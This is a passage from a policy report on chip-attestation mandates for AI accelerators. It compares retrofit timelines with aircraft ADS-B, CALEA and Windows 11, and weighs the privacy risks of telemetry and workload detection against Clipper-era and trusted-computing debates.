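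Manufacturing capacity also limits how fast owners could replace old chips. The forecaster's post suggests it would take three to five years to reproduce the computing power of the major data centres. At 2.6-fold growth, about nine months of output would match the entire existing stock, though nobody else could buy chips in that time. If a quarter of production went to replacements, the process would take about 20 months. Three to five years is therefore plausible only if growth slows or owners are reluctant to give up working chips, as most would be during a shortage.

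The law could also add a delay. CSIS describes a version of the Chip Security Act under which stronger mechanisms could become mandatory within two years, but the June 2026 amendment would give Commerce up to four years. Buyers could use that time to stock up on chips that lack these mechanisms.

Resale would then keep those chips in use. When a cloud company retires an A100, it may sell it to a smaller firm in another country, and exporters and officials have no reliable way to know who holds a chip after export, according to CNAS (2024). Old chips could even become more valuable, because buyers who want to avoid licences and monitoring have a reason to pay extra for them, and owners have a reason to repair them. A rule that applies only when a chip changes hands might also lead owners to keep old chips longer.

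Makers that do not take part create a limit that time alone cannot remove. If a share h of new computing power comes from chips that can't attest, the unattested share after t years is:

1 ÷ Gᵗ + h × (1 − 1 ÷ Gᵗ)

The unattested share never falls below h, the share of new computing power sold without attestation, however long the transition lasts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei supplied about 4% of the computing power sold in 2025. If Huawei alone stayed out, the unattested share after four years would be about 6%, compared with 2% if every supplier took part. About 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. If chips for China never supported attestation and that proportion held, the unattested share would be 12%. If only NVIDIA took part and kept about 60% of the market, it would be 41%.

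CNAS is optimistic about participation because a small number of allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. China's industry is still well behind. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Ansari warns, however, that this concentration is ending and may last only about as long as the new chips would take to develop and spread. If large-scale production starts in countries outside an agreement before then, h will rise, and waiting for old chips to retire will not bring it back down.

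## What happened when other equipment had to be upgraded by law?

No government has yet required owners to upgrade an entire stock of AI chips, so the best evidence about how they would respond comes from other equipment. The United States required position transmitters in aircraft and wiretapping functions in telephone networks, and Microsoft required a security chip in computers that run Windows 11. In all three cases, much of the older equipment did not meet the requirement by the first deadline, and outsiders later used the new feature for their own purposes.

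### Aircraft transmitters

An aircraft with ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) works out its own position, usually by satellite, and broadcasts it with its identity, altitude and speed. In May 2010, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a rule requiring the equipment, *Automatic Dependent Surveillance--Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Performance Requirements To Support Air Traffic Control*. It gave aircraft owners until 1 January 2020, more than nine and a half years, to comply. Owners need a transmitter to fly in most busy or high-altitude airspace, but those who stay out of that airspace never have to buy one.

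Owners paid nearly all of the cost, which the FAA put at $2.5 billion to $6.2 billion for the whole industry. An earlier FAA estimate for general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military, was $1.2 billion to $4.5 billion. The FAA expected about 247,000 aircraft to carry transmitters by 2035, nearly all of them in general aviation, so the cost was very roughly $5,000 to $19,000 per aircraft. Small propeller aircraft were probably near the lower end, because the average includes business jets. The FAA valued the benefits to general aviation at no more than $200 million, a sixth of the lowest cost estimate of $1.2 billion.

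The FAA also offered $500 rebates to owners of single-engine piston aircraft. Owners had reserved 20,000 rebates by November 2019, according to the FAA's *ADS-B Progress Report* (2019). Those rebates were worth at most $10 million, about 0.2% of what the FAA expected the industry to spend.

Most aircraft owners delayed fitting the required transmitters. In May 2018, eight years after the rule, only about 43,000 aircraft had working ones. The Transportation Department Office of Inspector General (2019) counted 73,421 on 1 June 2019, or 46% of the aircraft it expected to need one. Owners fitted almost 25,000 more between June and November 2019, about twice the monthly rate of the previous year.

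| Type of aircraft | Share with transmitters, 1 June 2019 | Share with transmitters, 1 November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Large airlines | 81% | 95% |
| Regional airlines | 73% | 92% |
| General aviation, jets and turboprops | 63% | 73% |
| General aviation, piston engines | 40% | 48% |

Installations continued after the deadline. NBAA (2020), a business-aviation association, reported 21,175 more by early June 2020. Adding these to the November count gives about 119,000 aircraft, or three-quarters of those expected to need a transmitter. This total excludes any fitted in the last two months of 2019. The FAA thought full compliance was possible by January 2023, more than 12 years after the rule.

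The gap was smaller when measured by flights. The FAA expected that aircraft without transmitters would make only 5% to 15% of daily flights in the regulated airspace just after the deadline, because the busiest aircraft already had them.

### How the FAA treated older aircraft

Aircraft built without an electrical system, such as gliders and balloons, are exempt, but they must avoid the busiest airspace. The owner of any other aircraft without a transmitter can ask permission for a particular flight at least an hour ahead, but controllers may refuse. In 2015 the FAA let operators keep older satellite receivers until the end of 2024 if they installed the new transmitter on time.

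The FAA refused to exempt about 150,000 small piston aircraft. It argued that it could not get the full benefits of the system, or save money by retiring radars, unless everyone in the regulated airspace took part.

Some early buyers had bought transmitters built to an older standard that did not satisfy the final rule, and the FAA estimated that an upgrade would cost $15,000 per aircraft. H100 owners would be in a similar position under a rule that relied on Fleet Intelligence's attestation.

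### From air safety to tax collection

During the consultation, pilots' groups warned that the government could use the broadcasts to watch aircraft continuously and charge them fees. The FAA replied that "there is no right to privacy" when flying in the national airspace. It added that the rule created no fees and that it would need another rule to introduce any.

This reply did not bind anyone else. The broadcasts are unencrypted, so anyone can collect them with a receiver bought in a shop. More than 100 US airports have signed up to a billing service that uses the data to charge landing fees, according to AIN's *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire* (2026). Los Angeles County uses the data to find aircraft with unpaid property tax and expects to collect about $38 million, according to Walsh's *California Pilots Challenge Use of ADS-B Data for Aircraft Taxes*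 (2026). Pilots object that they are paying for a safety system that the county now uses against them. The assessor replies that the data are public and that ignoring them would shift the tax burden to other people.

Florida, Montana and Louisiana have restricted the use of ADS-B data for billing. In October 2026 the House's aviation-safety bill contained a similar ban, but the Senate's did not. Banning one source of data may lead to the use of another. After Florida's ban, the city of Kissimmee proposed cameras that identify aircraft, according to *Kissimmee Proposes Cameras After ADS-B Billing Ban* (Ryan, 2026).

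The FAA treated government flights differently from private ones. Since July 2019, police and federal agencies have been able to get permission to switch off their transmitters on sensitive missions. Two months before the deadline, the FAA was still working on temporary aircraft codes to hide private owners' identities, and it listed privacy as one of the remaining barriers to compliance.

The requirement has also grown. In 2010 the FAA considered it premature to require aircraft to receive and display one another's broadcasts. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that negotiators from both chambers of Congress have now agreed to require this too.

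### Wiretapping functions in telephone networks

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), passed in October 1994, requires telephone companies to make their networks capable of court-authorised interception. The Attorney General may pay a company's reasonable costs for modifying equipment installed by 1 January 1995, and Congress authorised $500 million for this. Companies generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves. If the government did not agree to a company's request for payment for old equipment, the law counted that equipment as compliant until the company replaced or significantly upgraded it.

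The original deadline was 25 October 1998. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), no company had modified any equipment by March 1998, and the FBI had made no payments. The FBI and the industry were still arguing about what a compliant network had to do.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, added six required capabilities in 1999. A court sent four disputed capabilities back to the FCC in 2000, and the FCC confirmed them in April 2002. By then, companies had until 30 June 2002 to upgrade all their systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. That was almost four years later than planned.

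Government funding did not bring full compliance. The FBI spent $450 million on software licences, but these neither guaranteed that the software would work nor covered the companies' costs of activating it, according to a later audit by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. More than nine years after the law passed, FBI staff estimated that companies had activated the software on about 50% of the older wireless equipment and 90% of the newer equipment.

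The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found in 2006 that neither the FBI nor the FCC knew how many telephone companies the law covered, so even these percentages are uncertain. In 2007 Congress took back more than $40 million of the fund, which effectively ended the FBI's plans to pay more landline companies. Many of the remaining old switches could presumably stay as they were until their owners replaced them.

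In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several US telephone companies and might have reached the interception systems, which handle court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had copied some information covered by law-enforcement requests.

We can't conclude that CALEA caused the break-in, because the hackers also stole call records from other parts of the networks, and telephone companies would have needed some way to carry out wiretap orders even without the law. But gathering sensitive access in one place gives an intruder more to gain. For AI chips, this risk is greatest for a central licensing system that could switch off chips, and for records of who is using them. A signed report of a chip's identity and firmware would be much less valuable to a spy.

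### The security chip for Windows 11

Windows 11, which Microsoft released in October 2021, requires version 2.0 of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a root of trust for personal computers that can hold protected keys and attest to the software that started the machine. It also requires a processor from an approved list, which leaves out most models from before about 2018. Some owners only had to change a setting because their computer had a suitable TPM that was switched off, while others needed a new computer.

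Estimates of how many computers could not move to Windows 11 vary widely. The research firm Canalys put the number at about 240 million in 2023. In November 2025 Dell's chief operating officer put it at about 500 million, and said that another 500 million could run Windows 11 but had not yet switched. If Dell's figures are right, owners' lack of interest kept about as many computers from switching as unsuitable hardware did.

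Windows 11 overtook Windows 10 only in July 2025, nearly four years after Windows 11 was released, according to StatCounter, which measures website visits. Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 that October but offered extended security updates. Consumers could initially get one more year for $30, or free under certain conditions. Businesses could buy up to three years, starting at $61 per computer for the first year, with the price doubling each year. All three years would cost $427 per computer, enough to make many businesses consider buying a new one instead.

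The TPM is also now used for more than protecting Windows. The makers of some online games, including Valorant and Call of Duty, require players to turn it on to combat cheating. For these players, an optional security feature has become a condition of using someone else's service, which critics of trusted computing had feared two decades earlier.

### How the three transitions compare

| | ADS-B | CALEA | Windows 11 |
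|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed at first | 9 years 7 months | 4 years | 4 years until free support for Windows 10 ended |
| Time to near-full compliance | Nearly 10 years for large airlines; probably 12 or more for small aircraft | Unknown; only half of older wireless equipment after 9 years | Not reached after 4 years |
| Who paid | Owners, with $500 rebates for some | Government for some older equipment, companies for the rest | Owners |
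| Treatment of old equipment | Exempt without an electrical system, but barred from the busiest airspace | Could count as compliant until replaced if the government did not pay | Could keep running Windows 10, with extended updates for a limited time |
| Later use or attack | Landing fees and property tax | Foreign hackers obtained wiretap information | Anti-cheating checks in games |

Large airlines came closest to meeting their deadline. They had a fixed technical standard and many years to prepare, and they could not practically operate outside the regulated airspace. Telephone companies had a deadline before they had an agreed list of requirements. The Chip Security Act could repeat that problem if the Commerce Department does not decide what counts as proof until the requirement takes effect.

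A rebate that covered a tenth of the cost or less had little chance of changing the outcome. The CALEA payments were far more generous, but they bought licences rather than working systems. A government subsidising a chip retrofit would do better to pay after the chip had produced a valid report, as the FAA paid its rebates only after a successful test flight.

CALEA also shows why a regulator needs a list of owners from the start. Without one, the regulator can count compliant chips but can't calculate what share of the total they make up.

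### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

There are far fewer AI chips than personal computers, but many more than the roughly 160,000 aircraft expected to need transmitters under the ADS-B rule. Who owns the chips matters more than how many there are. xAI alone had 230,000 GPUs in June 2025, so one company's engineers could update more devices than all those aircraft owners combined. The GPUs are also in data centres with permanent technical staff, whereas each aircraft owner had to find a workshop.

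Some pilots complained that a transmitter could cost more than their aircraft was worth. Only owners of older chips, such as the A100, are likely to have the same problem. Cost should be less of an obstacle for chips that need only a firmware update.

Aircraft and telephone switches can stay in service for decades, so regulators could not wait for owners to replace them. But new AI chips are added so quickly that old ones soon make up a small share of the total, and a ten-year deadline like the FAA's would be far too long for most purposes. A government might achieve more by requiring attestation in new chips from an early date than by paying to modify old ones.

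The hardest difference to overcome is that some chip owners have strong reasons to hide. Most pilots who delayed wanted to avoid the expense, and the telephone companies were licensed businesses the government could easily find. A smuggler who is caught could lose the chips and be prosecuted, and a state that secretly trains a forbidden model would lose its advantage if anyone noticed. Neither would respond much to a rebate or to the end of software support.

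The FAA could also detect aircraft that did not cooperate, but there is no equivalent way to detect an A100 in an undeclared building. The FAA kept its primary radars, which detect an aircraft whether or not it transmits, and planned to keep about half of the other radars in busy areas around airports as a backup. Controllers could spot a false broadcast position by comparing it with the radar's.

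## What would hardware monitoring reveal about people who use AI?

Monitoring that records only a chip's identity and location would reveal almost nothing about most people who use AI, but access to their prompts and the AI's answers can reveal nearly everything. Records of power use, customers and workloads fall in between, although researchers have inferred personal details even from power readings. Technical safeguards could keep most of this information from a regulator, but how well they protect people depends on who chooses what to inspect and how many alarms are false.

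### Five kinds of data

| Data, least intrusive first | What collects it | Who holds it | What someone could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity and location | Fleet Intelligence, ping-based checks | NVIDIA, or whoever runs the landmarks | That a newsroom has moved its own server abroad; almost nothing about a cloud customer |
| Power and utilisation | Fleet Intelligence, cloud companies' own monitoring, proposed power meters | NVIDIA, the cloud company or a treaty verifier | When a laboratory is busy, and sometimes what it is running |
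| Customer identity | Cloud billing and background checks | The cloud company, and a government that demands the records | That a law firm rents GPUs, how many and when |
| Type of workload | Software that classifies power and utilisation readings | The cloud company or a regulator | That a laboratory is training a model, and perhaps what kind |
| Prompts and answers | Chatbot services, proposed network taps | The operator; a treaty verifier would get only fingerprints and agreed findings | A reporter's source, a client's legal trouble or a patient's illness |

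The order is approximate because data reveal more when combined. Utilisation readings alone might show that some GPUs were busy all weekend. With a customer's name attached, they might show that a law firm was processing a huge set of documents just before its client announced a merger.

Cloud companies already hold much of this information. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how these companies could help enforce AI rules, they collect customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, and know which hardware each customer rents and for how long. They track power use and network traffic to keep the service running, and some also record how busy each accelerator is. They typically can't inspect a customer's code or data. A monitoring law might therefore create few new records, but it could change who sees the existing ones and how long companies keep them.

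Cankaya's system of network taps, the most general verification proposal, captures evidence at the level of prompts and answers, but the verifier would receive only fingerprints and agreed findings. Cankaya argues that coarser figures, such as the total computation used for training, would not show whether someone was using an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

### What power readings can give away

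*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a GPU's standard counters as privacy-preserving because they measure physical effects such as power, temperature and memory use. The counters contain no prompts, training data or model weights, so they are far less intrusive than a log of conversations. But these measurements can still depend on what a user wrote.

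*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the power draw of an A100 GPU can reveal personal information about a user. Some recent models compress earlier parts of a conversation into a fixed-size memory. Many of these models also send each token to only a few of their internal subnetworks, called experts. The memory's contents affect which experts the model uses, which in turn affects the GPU's power draw. The researchers used an ordinary account to read the whole GPU's power draw while the model processed public text. From those readings, they could infer the age of the person whose earlier messages were in the memory.

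The people in this experiment were synthetic authors from a research dataset, and the attack needed many repeated requests within the target's own session. It would probably not work on Fleet Intelligence's records, which by default contain one reading a minute. Still, Fu and colleagues report that NVIDIA responded to an earlier attack of this kind by recommending that operators disable telemetry on partitioned GPUs and in confidential-computing deployments. A rule requiring continuous power readings from those machines would conflict with that advice.

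More detailed readings can reveal more about a prompt's content. In *RouteScan*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) counted the GPU threads working for each expert while a model read a prompt, and used the counts to detect harmful requests without seeing any text. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt, their system would score the harmful one higher more than 91% of the time, even for kinds of harm it had not been trained on. They could not reliably reconstruct full prompts from the counts, but they could still detect some general attributes of the input. They present the method as a way to audit a service without reading its users' messages, but a government could presumably train the same kind of detector to find political topics.

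### Can software recognise the type of work?

Policy papers often cite an accuracy of 95% for software that classifies workloads. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether classifiers could tell which neural network a job was training. Every job in the labelled data was AI training, so the result doesn't show that the classifiers could distinguish training from other work. Ansari, for example, misreports it as accuracy in identifying AI training.

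*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which came from 3,430 jobs that the researchers ran and labelled on a cluster of V100 GPUs at MIT, using ten families of neural network. Seven sensor readings from each GPU covered its utilisation, memory, temperature and power. Nobody was trying to disguise a job. Weiss and colleagues also split the data by GPU rather than by job, so recordings from the same job could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have made the task easier.

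The original result is more worrying for privacy than the version that policy papers cite. The ten model families include some designed for molecules, such as SchNet, and some designed for text, such as BERT. A cloud company with a similar classifier might learn from utilisation readings alone which field a secretive laboratory was working in.

More recent studies do separate training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari used nine standard counters, read once a second, on nine GPU models including the A100. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate. They then tested it on disguised training, and it detected only 43% to 87% of the hardest disguises that it had not been trained on.

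In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200, so the operator's software could not falsify the readings. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The probe took 10 million samples a second, but accuracy fell only slightly when they kept one sample in 256. A verifier could therefore collect much less data, leaving less to be misused later.

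A single meter for a whole data centre would be less intrusive still, because its readings combine the work of many users. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for the rhythm of training, in which thousands of chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods. However, all the data were simulated, and other loads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

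### Why most alarms would be false

Rule-breaking is probably rare, so even an accurate detector could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 workloads break a rule, and a detector flags 95% of violations and correctly clears 95% of innocent workloads. On average, it would flag 9.5 of the 10 violations and about 500 of the 9,990 innocent workloads. Fewer than 10 of the roughly 509 alarms would be real.

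In general, if a share p of workloads breaks the rule, the share of alarms that are real is:

sensitivity × p ÷ (sensitivity × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

The table applies this to three detectors. The figures for the second use the rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, and assume that the violations are hidden training runs and that all permitted work is something other than training.

| Detector | Violations flagged, out of 10 | Innocent workloads flagged, out of 9,990 | Share of alarms that are real |
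|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitive, 95% specific | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| 98.9% sensitive, 96.94% specific | 9.9 | 306 | 3.1% |
| 95% sensitive, 99.9% specific | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97% of the workloads their classifier labelled as training really were training. The share is lower in this example because training makes up only 0.1% of the workloads, compared with about 62% of the runs in their tests.

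The detector is still useful, because a flagged workload is 19 times as likely to break the rule as one chosen at random. The harm depends on what happens after an alarm. If an investigator reads the customer's data each time, about 500 innocent customers lose their privacy to find nine or ten violations. One of those customers could be a law firm with confidential client files. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each alarm leads to a report to a regulator.

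A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. Applying another 95% detector to the 509 flagged workloads would leave about 34 flagged, nine of them correctly. But two detectors that read the same power signal would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Continuous monitoring creates more chances for error. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that is trained only on permitted work and flags anything that looks different. On one H200, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That estimate is weak because it rests on a single alarm, and a verifier could choose to respond only when many GPUs raised alarms together. But the detector also flagged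 all permitted work of a kind missing from its training examples, so a laboratory could trigger alarms by starting a new kind of work.

False alarms are less of an obstacle for someone who needs to catch only a few people. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, trained classifiers to recognise questions about money laundering from the size and timing of a chatbot's encrypted replies, which an internet provider could observe. They projected that, with one such question among 10,000 others, the classifiers could find 5% to 20% of the target questions with no false alarms for 17 of 28 models. Their 11,716 unrelated questions were too few to measure such a low error rate directly. Missing at least 80% of targets would be unacceptable to a treaty inspector but might be acceptable to a police force looking for dissidents.

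### Fingerprints and random checks

Cryptographic commitments and random sampling protect people mainly by making it unlikely that anyone will examine a particular conversation. In Cankaya's example of a site with 17 billion requests a day, 11,000 daily checks would cover about one request in 1.5 million. Someone who sent 20 requests a day would have roughly a 0.5% chance each year of having any of them checked. Software inside the data centre would do the checking, so no person would normally read the text.

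This protection disappears if the verifier can choose what to check. Cankaya intends the operator's manifest to let the verifier target particular kinds of data. A verifier who also knew when a journalist had been online could try to target the journalist's conversations. The two sides could prevent this by jointly generating the random choices of what to check, as they would the values that overwrite packet headers.

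The operator has to keep the original data or be able to reproduce it, so a service that now deletes conversations immediately would have to change its practice. Auditors could re-examine old records with newer software, which Cankaya considers an advantage because a cheater would have to anticipate future methods. Auditors could also screen users' conversations years later under rules that did not exist when the users wrote them.

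Stored conversations also attract hackers and can leak by accident. Fu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which one misconfigured system exposed hundreds of millions of messages from tens of millions of AI assistant users. Fingerprints protect these records from the verifier, but they don't protect the operator's copy.

Even the agreed findings can reveal private information. A yes-or-no answer is only one bit of data, but it might show whether a reporter's notes mention a certain official, so the rules for what auditors may ask matter as much as the amount of data that leaves the building.

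### Monitoring inside a protected environment

The monitoring software could instead run inside the same protected virtual machine that handles the user's data. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes a design in which every request would pass through safety filters and the software would log how much computation each request used. A second protected system would review flagged requests under its own privacy rules. An auditor would use attestation to confirm that the approved software was running, without seeing any prompts.

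However, the attestation covers only the virtual machine that the auditor checks. The operator could start another one without filters on the same hardware. If a data centre had 10,000 GPUs that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1% of its capacity could carry out 10²⁴ operations in about four months. Gloria Z notes that this would reach the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty.

An auditor could try to close this gap by using the chip's performance counters to account for all of its work. But researchers have used such counters to extract secrets from protected virtual machines, in an attack called CounterSEVeillance. More complete monitoring could therefore reduce the privacy of people whose data are in those machines.

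The launch fingerprint may also leave out some things that affect the software. The security firm Trail of Bits stressed this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system, according to Gloria Z. An operator could use a setting outside the fingerprint to switch off a filter or start copying prompts without changing the attestation report.

Language models may also leak information through the order in which they access memory. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, found no systematic study of this leakage inside protected environments, so it would be premature to promise users that nothing can leak.

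### Hiding which chip signed the report

NVIDIA's attestation output includes a unique identifier for each GPU, so a verifier can track a chip over time. Direct anonymous attestation would prevent this tracking. The manufacturer gives each genuine chip a credential, and the chip proves mathematically that it has one without revealing which one. The TPM standard for personal computers already supports this method.

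Preventing anyone from linking a chip's separate reports would help a newsroom that runs its own server, because nobody could combine the reports into a history of the newsroom's activity. It would make little difference to chatbot users, since many of them share each GPU and the chip's identifier doesn't show who they are.

Anonymity also conflicts with what regulators need to know. An export official needs to know which chip is in Malaysia. An inspector who received 1,000 anonymous reports couldn't tell whether they came from 1,000 chips or one chip that answered 1,000 times. The method can give each chip a fixed pseudonym for a particular verifier, which would make counting possible but would also let that verifier track the chip. Anonymous attestation therefore suits a customer who only needs to know that a chip is genuine.

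### Leaving small users out

*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests applying safety rules only to customers who use large amounts of computing power. This would exempt nearly everyone who rents a few chips. A newsroom running eight H100s at 40% of their peak speed for a month would perform about 8 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/1,200 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Cloud companies could apply the exemption from their billing records, without looking at what anyone was running.

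A developer could evade the threshold by splitting a large training run among several cloud companies. To detect this, someone would have to combine the companies' customer records, including those of small customers. The exemption would then protect small customers from workload monitoring but not from identity checks.

It would also do little to protect people who use AI through a chatbot. The chatbot company uses a very large amount of computing power, so its traffic would be subject to monitoring, including prompts from people who have never rented a chip. Protecting these people requires limits on what the monitor can read.

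### Attestation that protects the user

Attestation can also let users check what a company does with their data. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, a company that sells private access to AI models, have all built services on this principle. Gloria Z describes their common pattern and some details of Tinfoil's version, which works roughly as follows:

1. When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor records a fingerprint of its software and configuration file.
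2. A small start-up program checks that the machine meets the requirements in that file. It also collects attestation reports from the GPUs and adds the results to the processor's signed report.
3. The customer's app requests the report and checks the signature and the fingerprint.
4. If the check succeeds, the app opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine. Only then does it send the prompt.

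The company that runs the servers handles only encrypted data, so customers don't have to take its word that nobody reads their prompts. For a law firm, this is much stronger protection than a privacy policy.

A fingerprint is useful only if someone has examined the software behind it, so the company has to publish its code or let outsiders audit it. Few customers could examine the code themselves, so most would rely on others to do it. Customers would also have to trust the chipmakers that set the keys. The protection ends when data leave the machine, so if the software forwards a prompt to an ordinary AI service, that service can read it.

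A company might also try to send one customer to a compromised server. Relays that hide who sent a request make this harder. So does a public log of every software release, because a special version for one person would be missing from the log.

Outsiders could check the monitors in the same way. If a government's monitoring software ran in a protected machine and its code were public, a civil-liberties group could confirm that the software released only the agreed findings. Gloria Z suggests that such audits could show that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance.

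An A100 can't provide this proof on its own, but a device such as ccAI could. Customers who send private data to older chips may therefore have as much reason as regulators to want the retrofit.

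## Who would control monitored chips, and what limits that power?

NVIDIA would have the most direct control over monitored chips, because it sets their keys, signs their firmware and runs the service that checks their reports. The US government could direct much of that control through export law. American constitutional law mainly protects people in the United States from the US government. It would do little to protect foreign owners, whom the current rules mostly affect, or to limit NVIDIA. Foreign owners' protection would depend more on how engineers and lawmakers design the monitoring.

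### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had developed to encrypt phone calls while leaving them open to wiretaps. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police authorized to wiretap the call could obtain both halves of the chip's key, use them to recover the call's key, and listen.

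In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw. The receiving chip tested the field with only a 16-bit checksum, so a user could try random fields until one passed. This took about 65,000 attempts on average, which a computer could make in under an hour. The chips would then encrypt the call as usual, but the field would be useless to the police.

Blaze's attack let users escape wiretaps but did not let strangers listen, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that works with technology companies, describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. Clipper is therefore better evidence that people will evade a mandated control than that outsiders will exploit one. Buyers also rejected the chip, and by the center's account, only one commercial phone ever included it.

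### Does tracking AI chips repeat Clipper?

Opponents of the Chip Security Act often compare it to Clipper. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that ping-based location checks differ because they need no new hardware and cannot read data, and because companies would run them openly.

An H100 would need only an update, whereas an A100 has no key to sign a reply with. But a firmware licence that can halt an H100 would also arrive as an update, so an owner should care more about what the new code can do than how it reaches the chip.

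The second and most important difference is that Clipper existed to give the government access to private conversations, whereas a signed reply to a timing signal contains no prompt, answer or model. However, Fleet Intelligence also collects power and utilisation readings, and the network taps proposed for a treaty would fingerprint the prompts themselves.

Company control of location data is a weaker safeguard than the Action Fund suggests. The Action Fund says companies would keep the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But CSIS notes that the 2025 bill would also let the Commerce Secretary monitor exported chips and collect data from exporters, and the June 2026 amendment would let Commerce keep its own record of each chip's location and user. NVIDIA may not resist government requests for data. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026),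 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the company was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the government.

A rule limited to pings would be far less intrusive than Clipper. Adding workload reports or a way to disable chips would bring it closer to Clipper.

The industry also argues that any mandated feature creates new weaknesses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that American and allied governments, armed forces and infrastructure companies use the same chips that NVIDIA exports. An attacker who found a flaw in the location mechanism might learn where those chips are, or disable them. Older chips could keep the flaw after engineers fixed it in newer ones.

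Building on the GPUs' existing attestation system, as the Action Fund suggests, reduces the risk, but new firmware can still contain mistakes. The harm a mistake could do depends on what the firmware is allowed to do. A flaw in code that only signs replies might reveal a location or cause a crash, but if the code can halt a chip, an attacker could use it to do so. A rule could limit location firmware to signing replies and require the manufacturer to fix the firmware's flaws for as long as owners have to run it.

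### The trusted-computing debate

Objections to attestation are older than AI accelerators. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a project to add protected memory and attestation to ordinary Windows computers. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, responded in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003). He welcomed most of the security features but objected to attestation as the industry had designed it, because it could protect other companies' interests against the computer's owner.

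A website could, for example, refuse to serve anyone whose computer reported running a rival company's browser. Nobody would have to send a report, but people who refused would lose the service. As more services demanded reports, owners would have less real choice about what to run.

Schoen proposed an "owner override", which would let an owner sitting at the computer make it report software other than what it was running. Websites could then no longer use the report against the owner, but the owner could still use attestation to detect an intruder's changes.

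An owner override would not work for AI chips, since a regulator checks a GPU because its owner might lie. It would also remove the protection that a hospital renting a GPU needs from the owner, in this case the cloud company. The alternative is to limit who may demand a report and what they may do with it.

Microsoft never released Palladium as first planned, but Schoen's prediction has partly come true. Some games now require a PC's security chip, and some banking apps won't run on phones whose operating system Google has not approved.

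How much freedom owners of AI chips would lose depends on which software the attestation report covers. An H100 already runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so reporting that firmware would take away little. Requiring approved software in the virtual machine would take away much more, because owners and tenants now choose that software.

Private companies could shut out people with older hardware even if no law required attestation. A model developer could release its decryption key only to chips that pass attestation, and a university's A100s could not then run the model even if they were fast enough. The developer has a fair reason, since an A100 cannot protect the model from whoever operates it, but that reason does not apply to a model anyone can download. A cloud marketplace or insurer that demanded attestation for every kind of work would exclude A100 owners even from work that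 involves no secrets.

### Switching chips off from a distance

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) argues against building remote disablement into chips. The company's GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and it says a built-in switch would give hackers a single point to attack. NVIDIA compares such a switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and contrasts it with optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

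NVIDIA's statement opposing a kill switch came days after China's internet regulator announced an investigation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. In July 2025 the regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip made for China. It cited claims from American experts that the chips could be tracked or remotely disabled, according to CSIS. NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors.

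These claims do not show that the H20 has a switch, and Beijing has its own reasons to encourage buyers to choose Chinese chips. But the episode shows that American discussion of such controls can damage trust before the controls exist. Neither NVIDIA nor an owner in China can easily prove that a complex chip has no hidden function.

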